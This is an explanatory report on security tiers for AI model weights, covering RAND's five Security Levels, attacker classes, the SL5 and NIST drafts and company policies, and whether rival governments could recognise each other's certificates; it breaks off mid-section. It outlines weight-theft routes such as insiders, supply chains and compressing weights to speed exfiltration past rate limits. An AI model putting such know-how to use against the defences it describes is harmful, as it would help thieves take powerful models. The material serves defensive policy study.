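# Security tiers for AI model weights that rival countries could mutually recognise

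## Security tiers, certificates and recognition

A security tier for AI model weights is one level on a scale of protection for the files that hold a trained AI model. Governments have reason to care about the tiers reached by foreign companies as well as their own, because if criminals or a third state copy a powerful model from a data centre in one country, every other country faces the consequences. Inspections would ease some of this concern, but few governments would let a rival's inspectors near their best models. Governments could instead accept certificates from the rival's own institutions. Friendly countries routinely accept each other's certificates for IT products such as firewalls and smart cards.

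### Model weights

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a description of how to combine them. The developer trains the model by running it over huge amounts of text and repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve its outputs. To use the model, someone loads the trained weights onto suitable chips, which do the arithmetic. This step doesn't require the developer, so anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring.

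Large AI models are expensive to train but cheap to run. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that studied weight theft, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being about three-quarters of a word. At that price, GPT-4's training budget would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. Newer models have long overtaken both, and the figures are only a guide to the relative costs, but the difference explains why theft is attractive. A thief avoids the computing bill, the data collection and the research that went into training. To run the stolen weights, the thief needs only chips and the model's architecture, meaning its structure before training, which RAND thinks an attacker might infer from the weights.

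Weights are also easier to guard than most of what an AI company knows. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and many engineers need to know it. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and most people who work with the model never need to copy the whole file. A company can therefore limit how fast data leaves its servers. At one megabit per second, a terabyte would take about three months to transfer. Security specialists call a specific measure like this a control.

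Security tiers make sense only for models whose weights have been neither published nor leaked. Anyone can download a published model, so guarding the developer's own copy protects nothing, which is why RAND leaves published models out of its study. A leak has the same effect, and nobody can reverse it. RAND counts one leak, arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing press reports on Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in early 2024.

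### Three ways to define a tier

One way to define a tier is by the attacker it should stop. RAND defines its five Security Levels, SL1 to SL5, this way. For example, a system at SL3 can likely withstand cybercrime syndicates and disloyal employees.

A tier can also be a list of controls, all of which an organisation must have in place to reach it. The US standards agency NIST publishes one such list, SP 800-171, and the US Department of Defense has a scheme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, with requirements at each level.

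A tier can instead record how thoroughly evaluators examined a system. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, does this with its Evaluation Assurance Levels, EAL1 to EAL7. Evaluators examine a product more thoroughly at EAL4 than at EAL2, but an EAL4 product may still be easier to break into than an EAL2 product.

A foreign government would most like to know which attackers a site can withstand, but this is the hardest thing to establish. Calling a site safe from a given class of attacker is a forecast about operations that mostly stay secret, and it can become wrong even if the site stays the same, because attackers improve. An auditor can check a list of controls far more easily, although RAND points out that a fixed list may draw attention away from an organisation's particular weaknesses. The depth of an examination is also easy to document,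 but it mainly shows how much effort the evaluators made.

Real schemes mix these approaches. RAND defines each level by the attacker a site should withstand, then lists the controls it estimates are the minimum for that level. The SL3 list includes SP 800-171. RAND warns that its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Two countries could both certify a site "at SL3", with one meaning that the site could withstand a crime syndicate and the other that an auditor had found every listed control in place. Any agreement between them would have to specify which meaning applies.

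### The chain behind a certificate

Larch Hill, an invented data centre in country A, holds the weights of the strongest model that any company in A has trained. Country B, a rival, wants to know whether someone could steal them. Institutions in A propose to answer with a certificate.

They start from a standard, the text that sets out what a site must achieve or have in place. B's experts can read and dispute it, so this step requires the least trust. But B still has to trust that A's drafters did not leave out a method of attack they knew about. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

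The company then decides which buildings, servers and staff it wants certified. RAND distinguishes five environments in which a company must protect a model, from training and research to a customer's own premises. It also lists extra, less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways attackers get in. Even a perfect certificate for Larch Hill gives B little assurance if a researcher keeps a second copy of the weights in another building, so B must trust the company's account of where the copies are.

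The evaluation laboratory is next. Its staff visit Larch Hill, read the designs, question employees and try to break in. According to the official Common Criteria portal, evaluators should be "competent and independent licensed laboratories". B must trust their skill and honesty. It must also trust that the company showed them everything and that Larch Hill was operating as usual on the day of the visit.

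The laboratory passes its findings to a certification body, which reviews them and issues the certificate. This body is often part of the state. Sweden's certification body for IT products, for example, is part of FMV, the country's defence materiel administration. If A's is also part of the state, B must trust an agency of a rival government to refuse a certificate to that country's leading AI company when the company doesn't meet the standard. B will probably see only the certificate and a short summary, because the laboratory's full report would help thieves plan a break-in.

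An accreditation body confirms that both the laboratory and the certification body are competent and impartial. AI already has a working example of accreditation, but it covers management practices, not the protection of weights. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, the international standards organisations ISO and IEC published a standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023, and a second one in 2025 for the bodies that audit against it. Private certification bodies, not ISO, do the audits, combining two of the roles that are separate in Larch Hill's chain. In January 2026 the UK Accreditation Service accredited one of these bodies, the British Standards Institution. Even with accreditation, B still has to decide whether to trust the accreditor. If the accreditor also belongs to A, every party that has vouched for Larch Hill so far answers to the same government.

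B takes part only in the last link of the chain, the recognition arrangement, in which governments agree to treat each other's certificates as equal to their own, usually up to a stated tier called the recognition limit. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), all signatories recognise the certificates that authorised schemes issue. B must trust A to keep its institutions as good as they were when B signed. In exchange, B can obtain a say in how the members check on one another, and the chain's value to B depends heavily on how good those checks are.

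### Mutual recognition

Countries can recognise each other's certificates without having the same rules. France and Germany each run a quick product certification with a fixed-length process, called CSPN in France and BSZ in Germany. Under the *BSZ CSPN mutual recognition agreement*, each country keeps its national process, and the two try to guarantee a "consistent and comparable level of assurance". They also agree to discuss their methods openly and work from a common approach. Common Criteria members share more, since they all evaluate against one standard, but FMV notes that each country still has its own organisation, rules and processes.

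Two governments could adopt identical rules and still reject each other's certificates because each doubted the other's auditors. *Compliance of products with embedded artificial intelligence*, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, discusses a common regulatory arrangement for products with built-in AI. One of its concerns is that different economies might interpret or test the requirements differently. A shared text reduces those differences but doesn't remove the need for someone to do the testing.

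One-sided acceptance is simpler than either. B's government could decide on its own to accept A's certificates, without any promise from A to accept B's. B could withdraw its acceptance at any time, but it would have no right to inspect A's laboratories, because A would have signed nothing.

A government that recognises a foreign certificate for a firewall usually lets its own agencies buy the firewall. Recognising a certificate for the weights at Larch Hill would have to have a different effect, because B is not buying the model and A would be alarmed if B obtained a copy. B might, for example, count A's company as having met a commitment, or drop a demand to inspect. Negotiators would need to write that effect down, because otherwise B could accept the certificate without changing its conduct.

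Mutual recognition of SL5 certificates is awkward in a way that product certification mostly is not. RAND defines SL5 as protection from top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions. If A and B are both leading powers, the attackers Larch Hill must keep out include B's own intelligence services. A would be asking B to accept a certificate that B's spies cannot get in, and B may know better than anyone in A whether that is true.

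### Products and working sites

Most of what governments know about recognising security certificates comes from certifying products, but data centres differ from products in ways that matter at almost every step of the process.

A company can send a firewall to a laboratory, which can take it apart, break it and ask for another. Units of the same version should behave alike, so findings about one apply to the rest. The FMV document calls for evaluation to be repeatable and reproducible, which is realistic for a product because if B doubts A's laboratory, it can buy the same firewall and repeat the tests itself.

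Larch Hill is a single site, and its security depends on guards, shift patterns, who holds which password and whether staff follow procedure when they are tired. RAND's measures for SL3 include a programme against insider threats, frequent searches of the premises for intruders and routine searches for unauthorised devices. An evaluator has to watch people do these things more than once. SL3 also calls for very frequent software updates, which make the site safer but mean that the system a laboratory examines in March will differ from the one running in June.

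Examining a site puts it at risk, because a visitor who learns enough to judge the defences also learns a good deal about how to beat them. SL4 measures include meticulously logging all access and prohibiting devices near where the weights are stored, so an evaluation team would have to leave its own test equipment outside. The company can manage the risk from A's own laboratory through vetting and contracts. But the tier's rules are a reason not to admit B's experts, and without access B cannot repeat the test.

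But some parts of a site are products. At SL4, RAND asks for hardware that limits how fast data can leave and for specialised hardware at every external interface. A manufacturer could send these devices to laboratories in both countries before installation. B would then know what the devices do, but would still have to take A's word that Larch Hill had installed them, connected them properly and left no cable that bypasses them.

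Management-system certificates, such as those under ISO/IEC 42001, seem to fit a data centre more closely because the auditor examines an organisation. The auditor checks whether a company assigns responsibility, assesses risks, documents its decisions, monitors performance and responds to problems. A company can do all of this conscientiously and still lose its weights to a capable intelligence service.

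### The position in December 2026

As of December 2026, no arrangement has surfaced publicly under which governments recognise each other's certificates for weight security. The closest multilateral text is the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), available on the Dutch government's website, Government.nl. Nine governments, including those of France, Japan and the United Kingdom, signed it on 9 November together with nine companies. They commit to a common framework for evaluating leading models, with common technical standards and independent third-party evaluation. The declaration does not cover certifying the security of weights or recognising such certificates. Neither the United States nor China signed, although the American companies Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did.

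Washington and Beijing have begun to talk about AI directly. In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. Nine days later, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, BigGo Finance reported in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. The leaders also agreed that humans should stay in charge of military AI, but neither side had explained how this would work, according to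 Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

The two governments are therefore willing to agree on aims, but a certificate for Larch Hill would require more of them. Suppose B's government believes A would issue a false certificate whenever it expected not to be caught. Up to which tier, if any, and with what added checks, would A's certificate still give B good reason to forgo its own inspection?

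## Expert judgement: how the five Security Levels were drawn up

The five Security Levels come from a single RAND study, *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), written to give AI companies and governments a shared vocabulary for how well a company protects its weights. Known leaks were far too few to show which defences work, so the study relied heavily on interviews. Any government that accepts a certificate "at SL3" is therefore also accepting the interviewees' judgement.

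### The experts and the attackers

RAND interviewed 32 experts, though the study's conclusion gives the total as 31. Fourteen held senior posts at leading AI companies, eight of them in information security. Four were independent AI specialists who had worked at such companies. Six were government staff who worked on information security for national security, six were prominent figures in the security industry, and two specialised in insider threats. RAND thanks 18 experts by name, and others who preferred to stay anonymous.

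With the experts' help, the authors sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, according to the people, time, money and access behind them.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure, no access |
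| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; an insider has access but far fewer resources |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover |
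| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The class names are only illustrations, and the definitions override them. The definitions suit an agreement between rivals because they name no country. B could accept OC4 as a description of an attacker without admitting that it had ever run such an operation. RAND estimates that the most capable countries can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but OC5 covers only the handful they care about most.

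OC3 covers two different kinds of attacker. A criminal gang has skill and equipment but starts outside the organisation, while a disloyal employee may have little skill but already has access. RAND grouped them because defending against either costs about the same. The necessary measures only partly overlap, so an SL3 site needs both sets.

### Scoring the attacks

*Securing AI Model Weights* then lists 38 ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights (attack vectors) and groups them into nine categories. Four concern computer systems directly: running unauthorised code, misusing real credentials such as passwords, undermining the access control system, and bypassing it. The other five are attacks specific to AI, gaining access to data or networks that are hard to reach (including isolated networks), unauthorised physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence (recruiting,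 pressuring or planting people).

An attack vector normally needed a documented real-world case to be listed. The list also includes some vectors that most of the experts who commented thought were new but likely, and a few for which several experts vouched that secret cases existed. A rival government can look up the documented cases, but it would have to trust the experts' word on the secret ones, which mostly concern attacks by states.

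For each vector and each class of attacker, the experts estimated the chance that a single operation would succeed. Nevo and colleagues used a scale of 1 to 5 in equal bands of 20 percentage points, so 1 means a chance of up to 20 per cent and 5 means more than 80 per cent. The experts gave initial scores, commented on the provisional results and then discussed them in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors. Some offered ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so Nevo and colleagues describe the final scores as a "center of mass" of opinion and not a mathematical average. They disregarded an expert's view where evidence directly contradicted it, for example when someone called an attack infeasible for a class of attacker that had already carried it out.

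When scoring each attack, the experts usually had to imagine it being used against an average technology company with roughly SL1 protection. They counted it as a success if it helped the attacker towards the weights, even if it didn't deliver them. Each score also covers only one attempt. If an attack has a 10 per cent chance of success, which is well within the range for a score of 1, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

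The number of vectors that score above 1, a measure of the defender's task, rises from 10 for OC1 to 15 for OC2, 29 for OC3, 37 for OC4 and all 38 for OC5. The largest jump comes at OC3, the class that includes insiders. Nine vectors score 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for at least one of the two state-level classes, although the text of the study gives eight and its summary "about a dozen". Such discrepancies do little harm in a guide for security teams, but governments would have to resolve them before basing a certificate on the scores.

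### From scores to levels

A control's level depends on the attack it is meant to stop. The control enters at the level with the same number as the weakest class of attacker that scored above 1 for that attack. Each level also includes all the controls of the levels below it.

Suppose the panel had scored a way into Larch Hill through a contractor at 1, 1, 2, 4 and 5 for OC1 to OC5 (these scores are invented). OC3 is the weakest class with a score above 1, so stricter checks on contractors would first be required at SL3. Suppose also that only three experts had commented on OC3, and that their scores of 1, 2 and 2 averaged 1.67, which rounds to 2. If one of them lowered a 2 to a 1, the average would fall to 1.33, which rounds to 1, and the checks would move up to SL4. Without the checks, Larch Hill would fail SL3 under the original scores but could pass under the new ones, although nothing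 at the site had changed. The real scores were not strict averages, but most experts commented on a minority of vectors, so one person's opinion could have mattered this much.

RAND used the rule as a starting point. RAND also considered how controls interact and how much a site needs backup defences in case some fail, and revised the lists in several rounds with the experts. For example, SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight, and nobody could derive these numbers from the feasibility scores. Another government could therefore ask its own experts to redo the scores, but it could not recalculate the lists from them.

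| Level | Definition: a system that... | Typical controls |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | can likely thwart amateur attempts (OC1) | Multifactor authentication; a log of who accessed the weights and when |
| SL2 | can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts, meaning moderate-effort or untargeted attacks (OC2) | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; testing by an accredited outside organisation; qualified staff on call day and night |
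| SL3 | can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats (OC3) | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard; approval by two people for changes to sensitive code |
| SL4 | can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | Confidential computing, in which a protected part of the chip keeps the weights secret even while using them; vetting of investors |
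| SL5 | could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations by the top such institutions (OC5) | Weights on a completely isolated network or in special tamper-proof hardware; supervision of everyone who enters |

The definition of SL5 is worded more weakly than the others. At SL1 to SL4 the system "can likely" stop the attacker, but at SL5 someone "could plausibly" claim that it does. In 2024 RAND thought that no organisation could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues have since begun to write SL5 up as a standard for AI data centres (*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, 2026).

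The scores mostly estimate how likely an attack is to work against a company with basic protection, which helps show where a control is needed. They do not estimate how likely the same attack is to work against a site with every SL3 control in place. The claim that such a site can likely stop a crime syndicate rests instead on the experts' overall view of the list of controls. The study did not test this claim by having a skilled team attack a site built to SL3.

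### Where the experts agreed and where they split

The experts broadly agreed on what attackers in OC1 to OC3 can do, but agreed much less about OC4 and OC5. Their views on ordinary hacking were closer than their views on physical entry, suppliers and human intelligence. They disagreed particularly about side channels (timing, power use or radio emissions that reveal a machine's secrets) and about access to large stocks of software vulnerabilities unknown to the software's makers. Most agreed that the feasibility of attacks specific to AI was very uncertain.

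The experts strongly agreed on the lists of security measures for SL1 and SL2. At SL3 they disagreed over details, such as whether the list should be slightly stricter or looser and whether to add or remove a few measures. Their disagreement over SL4 and SL5 was fundamental. Some thought the SL3 list would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The extra controls at SL4 and SL5 are a waste of money if the first group is right, and an SL5 certificate is worthless if the second group is.

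The most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those likely to hurt productivity and collaboration. For example, some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls sharply, perhaps to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. The experts also argued heatedly over limits on how fast data can leave a server.

Secrecy probably explains some of the remaining disagreement. RAND notes that even some senior security experts don't know about certain tools that states use, or assume the tools can't work. People who have seen classified cases will score an attack differently from people who haven't, and a workshop can't resolve the difference if the cases must stay secret. A middling score is then misleading, because it may match nobody's opinion. For example, the published score could be 3 if half a panel scored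 an attack 1 because they had never heard of it succeeding, and half scored it 5 because they had.

For SL1 and SL2, A and B could each convene its own panel and expect similar lists. The same is probably true of SL3, after some bargaining over details. At SL4 and SL5, a single panel chosen by RAND could not agree on what was needed, so there is little reason to expect two panels from hostile countries to agree.

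The negotiations at those levels would also be strange, because B's best-informed experts would be the people who know how B breaks into places like Larch Hill. If they asked for an additional control, they would hint at a technique. They could instead keep quiet and leave Larch Hill open to B's spies, so A could not take their silence as a sign that the list was complete.

On this evidence, a recognition limit at SL2 would have solid expert support and one at SL3 reasonable support, but neither level is meant to keep out a capable state. B could still learn from a sound SL3 certificate that criminal gangs, terrorists and disloyal employees probably could not steal the model, but not whether a third country's intelligence service could.

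The experts agreed more about which measures belong on each list than about which ones contribute most to security. This matters for recognition because real sites rarely match a list exactly. A might say that Larch Hill lacks one control but makes up for it with another, and B cannot judge whether the substitute is adequate unless the two sides agree on how much each control contributes. RAND warns against some substitutions, because extra protection against hacking does not close a gap in physical security.

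### What the lists leave open

RAND did not write the lists as a standard and accepts that an organisation may achieve the same goals in a slightly different way. Much of the wording is loose. For example, SL4 requires more guarding than SL3, and SL5 significantly more than SL4, but an auditor could not pass or fail a site on those terms. Other entries are precise, such as SL3's limit of 20 people who are able to copy the weights. Two governments would need to rewrite the vague entries before they could certify against the lists, and each rewrite would reopen the arguments that the experts had.

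How well a list of controls protects weights also depends on the country. Most of RAND's analysis of state attackers assumes that a foreign government is trying to copy the weights secretly. RAND warns that weights will be significantly harder for companies to secure where the intelligence services have a history of using state power for cyber or physical operations inside their own country. Two data centres with identical controls could therefore not be equally secure, and a certificate that recorded only the controls would not show the difference.

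RAND does not say which countries its warning covers, and rivals would disagree about which ones it should. Its examples of companies giving authorities access include Carnivore, a wiretap tool that the FBI used with court authorisation in the late 1990s and early 2000s. A foreign government could argue that the warning applies to the United States too.

B may assume that A's government can obtain any model in A whenever it wants. B still has a reason to care, because the certificate would not cover a copy that an agency holds outside Larch Hill.

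### Whether the panel can speak for other countries

A government outside the United States could reasonably object that people close to American companies and agencies wrote the scale. Eighteen of the 32 experts worked, or had worked, for leading AI companies. In its disclaimer that the study doesn't necessarily represent the views of participants' institutions, RAND names only the US government. The two peer reviewers came from RAND itself and from another American think tank, the Center for a New American Security. Dan Lahav, the second author, is chief executive of the AI security company Irregular, according to the company's web page about the study, *Securing AI Model Weights*.

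The lists also depend on American documents at every level. SL1 to SL4 each refer to a stage of a security model from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. SL4 adds FedRAMP High, a set of US government requirements for cloud services, and SL5 refers to the protection the United States requires for Top Secret information.

Any bias from these ties could run in either direction. AI companies would have to pay for the controls, so their staff might prefer fewer of them, while a security company gains if its customers want more protection. Nevo and colleagues published only combined scores, so outsiders cannot check whether company staff scored attacks differently from government staff.

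The objection is weak at the lower levels, because criminals in different countries use much the same techniques and the study gives hundreds of real-world examples that anyone can look up. RAND also published its interview protocol, so a sceptical government could repeat the exercise with its own experts. The American standards are not much of an obstacle either, since RAND accepts an equivalent to SP 800-171 and doesn't require FedRAMP certification.

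The objection is much stronger at SL4 and SL5. Experts from one group of countries know mainly about the operations their own side has carried out or detected, so if B has a technique that nobody has ever detected, the panel could not have scored it. Equivalence is also harder to establish, because showing that Larch Hill's protection matched the American rules for Top Secret information might require A to reveal how it protects its own secrets.

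### When the secret is in people's heads

RAND later applied the same scale to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker. It drew on a different group of twenty experts, who took part in a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, half in person and half remotely.

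This time the experts rated how well defences would work, not only how feasible the attacks were. The authors compared the two sets of ratings to find levels that were too weak or too strong. This partly closes the gap in the 2024 method, although the evidence is still opinion. Each expert gave only yes-or-no ratings, which the authors combined and converted to a five-point scale.

The experts again agreed on the two lowest levels. Their main dispute over physical security split them by profession. Some with a background in traditional cybersecurity doubted that measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms were necessary or worth the money, while those from the intelligence community mostly considered them essential against states. A panel with more intelligence officers would presumably have written stricter upper levels, so the choice of experts seems to matter even before a second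 country is involved. The new study reuses the earlier one's framework and shares two of its authors, so it is not an independent check.

A thief who steals weights has a working model at once, while one who steals a training method still needs chips, data and engineers to train a model, but can use the method again for every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

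Many defences for weights rely on the file being large, but an idea may be very short. Workshop participants said that some of the most important insights could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. One example was the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. The new study lists 44 attack vectors, of which 38 come from the 2024 list and six are new. The experts thought that even amateurs could manage several of them, because these depend more on staff mistakes and poor procedures than on the attacker's skill.

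The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it. At ISL2, researchers share sensitive work only with the teams that need it. ISL3 adds formal compartments, each with a list of who may enter, and ISL4 separates the compartments with encryption. At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. This level also bans remote work on the protected insights, restricts travel and includes on-site living quarters.

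Certifying this would be much harder than certifying the protection of weights. An auditor at Larch Hill can search the servers for copies of a file and check who can open it, but can't establish how many people know an idea. The upper levels also include controls on employees' travel, relationships and social media. To verify these, an auditor would have to look into the private lives of A's leading researchers, and A would be very unlikely to let B's experts do that.

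A company can also protect its weights and its know-how to different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of level 4 for weights and level 2 for know-how. A certificate would therefore have to state which of the two it covers. Larch Hill could hold a valid SL4 certificate for its weights while a former employee explained to a third country how to train a similar model.

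## Texts compared: what standards, company policies and laws require

RAND's 2024 lists are too loosely worded for an auditor to test Larch Hill against them. Standards writers, AI companies and legislators have since produced texts on protecting weights. For each text, B would want to know what a tier means, what evidence a company must produce, who examines that evidence, and whether a foreign certificate could count.

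### Why ordinary security standards fall short

Auditors already check large companies against general security standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001 for managing information security. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the American think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compares the most widely used standards with the needs of a data centre that trains leading models for a single owner. Many of the controls in these standards apply to such a data centre, but the standards were not designed for AI training.

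One gap in existing standards is that they do too little to protect checkpoints. During a training run that lasts weeks, software regularly saves the state of the model so that a breakdown does not destroy the work. Each of these checkpoints is also a portable copy of the weights. Operators can't stop making them, because hardware at this scale fails daily and sometimes hourly (Guo and Tomlinson, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, 2026).

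Another gap is that ordinary security tools mostly inspect data as it enters or leaves a site. In a training cluster, enormous volumes of data move between chips over links that have no point where a tool could inspect it.

In February 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation found that companies either treated these sites as traditional data centres or improvised their own controls, without a consistent basis for assurance. Two companies in the same country could therefore both call a site highly secure and mean different things. The think tank recommends starting from a proven catalogue of controls, such as NIST SP 800-53, and adding what AI requires, which security specialists call an overlay.

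### The SL5 standard

The SL5 standard is an overlay of this kind. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that began work in March 2025, and version 0.1 appeared in March 2026. The group aims to give American AI companies the option of reaching SL5, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page by the Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that runs the group. The target is that by 2028 or 2029 a company could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, as did a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA).

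The standard keeps RAND's OC5 definition of the attacker but covers more than weights. A company must also protect research that would help others build a similar model, the data that goes into its models, and the models' outputs, which a thief could use to train an imitation.

NIST SP 800-53 is a general catalogue of controls, many of which contain blanks for each organisation to fill in. SL5 entries typically copy the NIST text word for word, fill in some of the blanks and add guidance. The SL5 web edition, which Thiergart and colleagues updated in June, has 43 controls in ten families.

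These 43 controls cover only what companies must plan years ahead, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. SL5 needs many others, which later versions will map to existing US government requirements. Larch Hill could therefore meet every control in version 0.1 and still fall short of SL5, so a certificate would have to name the version as well as the level.

#### Limiting how fast data can leave

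SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", is the control that deals most directly with theft. The NIST text requires an organisation to prevent information from being taken out and to test this at a frequency it chooses. The SL5 guidance adds a physical limit on how fast data can leave the part of the network that holds the weights. Hardware enforces the limit, so it still works if an attacker has taken over the software or nobody has noticed the theft.

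Thiergart and colleagues ask the company to choose its own limit, one that makes theft infeasible within an acceptable time given the model's size. Suppose Larch Hill's model takes up 5 terabytes, or 40 trillion bits, and A wants a theft by this route to take at least two years, or about 63 million seconds. Dividing the bits by the seconds gives a limit of roughly 630,000 bits per second. At about 32 bits per token of text, all users outside the protected area would have to share about 20,000 tokens per second.

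The theft would take six months instead of two years if a thief who had broken in could first compress the weights from 16 bits each to 4 and accept a less precise copy. The limit also relies on the model being much larger than the legitimate output that has to cross the boundary. Otherwise, the standard calls for other controls. To save capacity, a company can remove the model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave, or move data-heavy programs inside the boundary.

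This is one of the easiest controls in the standard to certify across borders. A and B could agree on a minimum time that stealing the weights should take, and laboratories in both countries could test the device that enforces the limit. But B would also need to know the model's size, which companies tend to keep secret.

#### Isolating the weights

SC-7(21) governs what sits behind the boundary. The NIST text requires an organisation to isolate parts of its system but lets it decide which parts and for what purpose. The SL5 standard specifies both. The isolated parts are "Weight Enclaves", which hold everything that needs direct access to the weights, including the systems for training the model, running it and studying its internal workings.

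Each enclave must be in a single building. A company may have several enclaves, but no network may connect them directly. The enclaves sit within a larger network that has no connection to the outside world. Only software that the company has tested and cryptographically signed may run inside an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Experiments that a model designs and runs itself take place in the larger network, away from the weights.

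If a company needs to move more data between enclaves than the speed limit allows, it must carry the data on encrypted storage devices. This could make it impractical to train one model across several sites, a problem the task force lists as unresolved. A courier could also carry out a complete copy of the model, so certification would require auditors to check the encryption keys and track the devices' journeys as well as inspect the network.

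#### Who would check an SL5 site

The standard's rules for buildings borrow from ICD 705, the US rules for rooms where people handle the most sensitive intelligence. The company's own chief security officer or site security manager approves the room instead of the official who normally would. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government approval.

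One employee of the company that wants the certificate would replace Larch Hill's chain of evaluation laboratory, certification body and accreditor. It is fairly clear that B, as a rival, could not rely on the result. The task force may have had little choice in a first draft meant for private companies, but A and B could keep the technical requirements and replace the approver.

The visitor rules alone would not keep foreign auditors out. People without the company's highest clearance may enter the protected areas if someone who holds it escorts them throughout and the company logs what they do. Visitors cannot bring wireless devices, cameras or microphones. An auditor from B could therefore walk through Larch Hill, but could learn only by looking and asking questions.

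The references to US standards and rules are a bigger obstacle. Devices that encrypt traffic between buildings must pass validation at Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US standard for cryptographic equipment. The task force prefers NSA-certified encryptors where the government will cooperate. Other entries refer to US rules on shielding rooms and cables so that stray signals don't reveal secrets. FIPS 140-3 draws on international ISO/IEC standards, so another country could test equipment against much the same requirements. But NSA approval wouldn't persuade a rival government to install an encryptor. A Chinese operator would more naturally start from the Multi-Level Protection Scheme, China's own graded security system.

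### SL3 and the work at NIST

A precise standard for SL3, where experts agree much more than at SL5, would probably be more useful to rivals. Jair Aguirre of RAND presented an "SL3 Standard" on 22 July 2026, according to the programme of a meeting on AI data centres NIST (2026) hosted. The text has not appeared publicly, so a rival's experts cannot read its requirements and dispute them.

In the same session, Bennett Tomlinson of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), NIST's AI centre, presented a framework for a data-centre security standard. The programme also included a University of Bristol talk on using a framework from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre for an AI supercomputer, so even close allies seem to start from their own national texts.

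Days after the meeting, NIST opened its own draft, SP 800-239, for comment. Guo and Tomlinson describe it as an analysis of threats and security gaps that should lay the groundwork for later guidelines. They compare AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has a security overlay, and identify model theft as a major threat. They also call for sorting raw data, intermediate data and weights by the protection each needs. This sorting would have to come before any tiers. NIST guidance of this kind is voluntary for private companies.

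The NIST draft covers only the computing environment. The site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff belong to a separate effort. Version 0.1 of the SL5 standard is strong in several of those areas, so the two texts partly complement each other. A certificate based only on the NIST draft could be issued to a site that protects its servers well but doesn't control who enters the building.

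Guo and Tomlinson argue that operators need automatic, real-time records of every point where a person or system handles the data, because an AI data centre keeps changing after an audit. A foreign government might learn more from such records than from a yearly certificate, if it could confirm that nobody had altered them.

### Company policies

Companies began writing their own security commitments before the standards appeared. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares twelve companies' policies as they stood in 2025. All twelve policies have a component on preventing unauthorised access to weights. The companies include American firms, Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Cohere of Canada, but no Chinese company.

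The company policies use different standards for security. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework recommended specific RAND levels for specific dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's April 2025 framework used the company's own capability ratings, High and Critical, to decide when a model needed stronger security. Anthropic's policy has moved furthest from fixed tiers, for reasons that bear directly on mutual recognition.

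#### Anthropic's recommendation and its own plan

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. RAND's SL4 appears only in the recommendations. Anthropic thinks security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" would probably be necessary for models that can stand in for scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that can automate AI research. It says it cannot commit to these recommendations unless others follow them too.

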